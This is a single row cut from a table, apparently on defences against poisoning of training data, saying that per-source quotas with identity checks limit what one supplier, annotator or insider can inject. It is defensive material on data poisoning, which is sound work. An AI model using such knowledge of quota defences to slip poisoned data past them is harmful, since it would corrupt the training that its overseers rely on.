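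| Quotas with identity checks | One supplier, annotator or insider | Whatever the quota allows | Any size, if nobody can override the quota |
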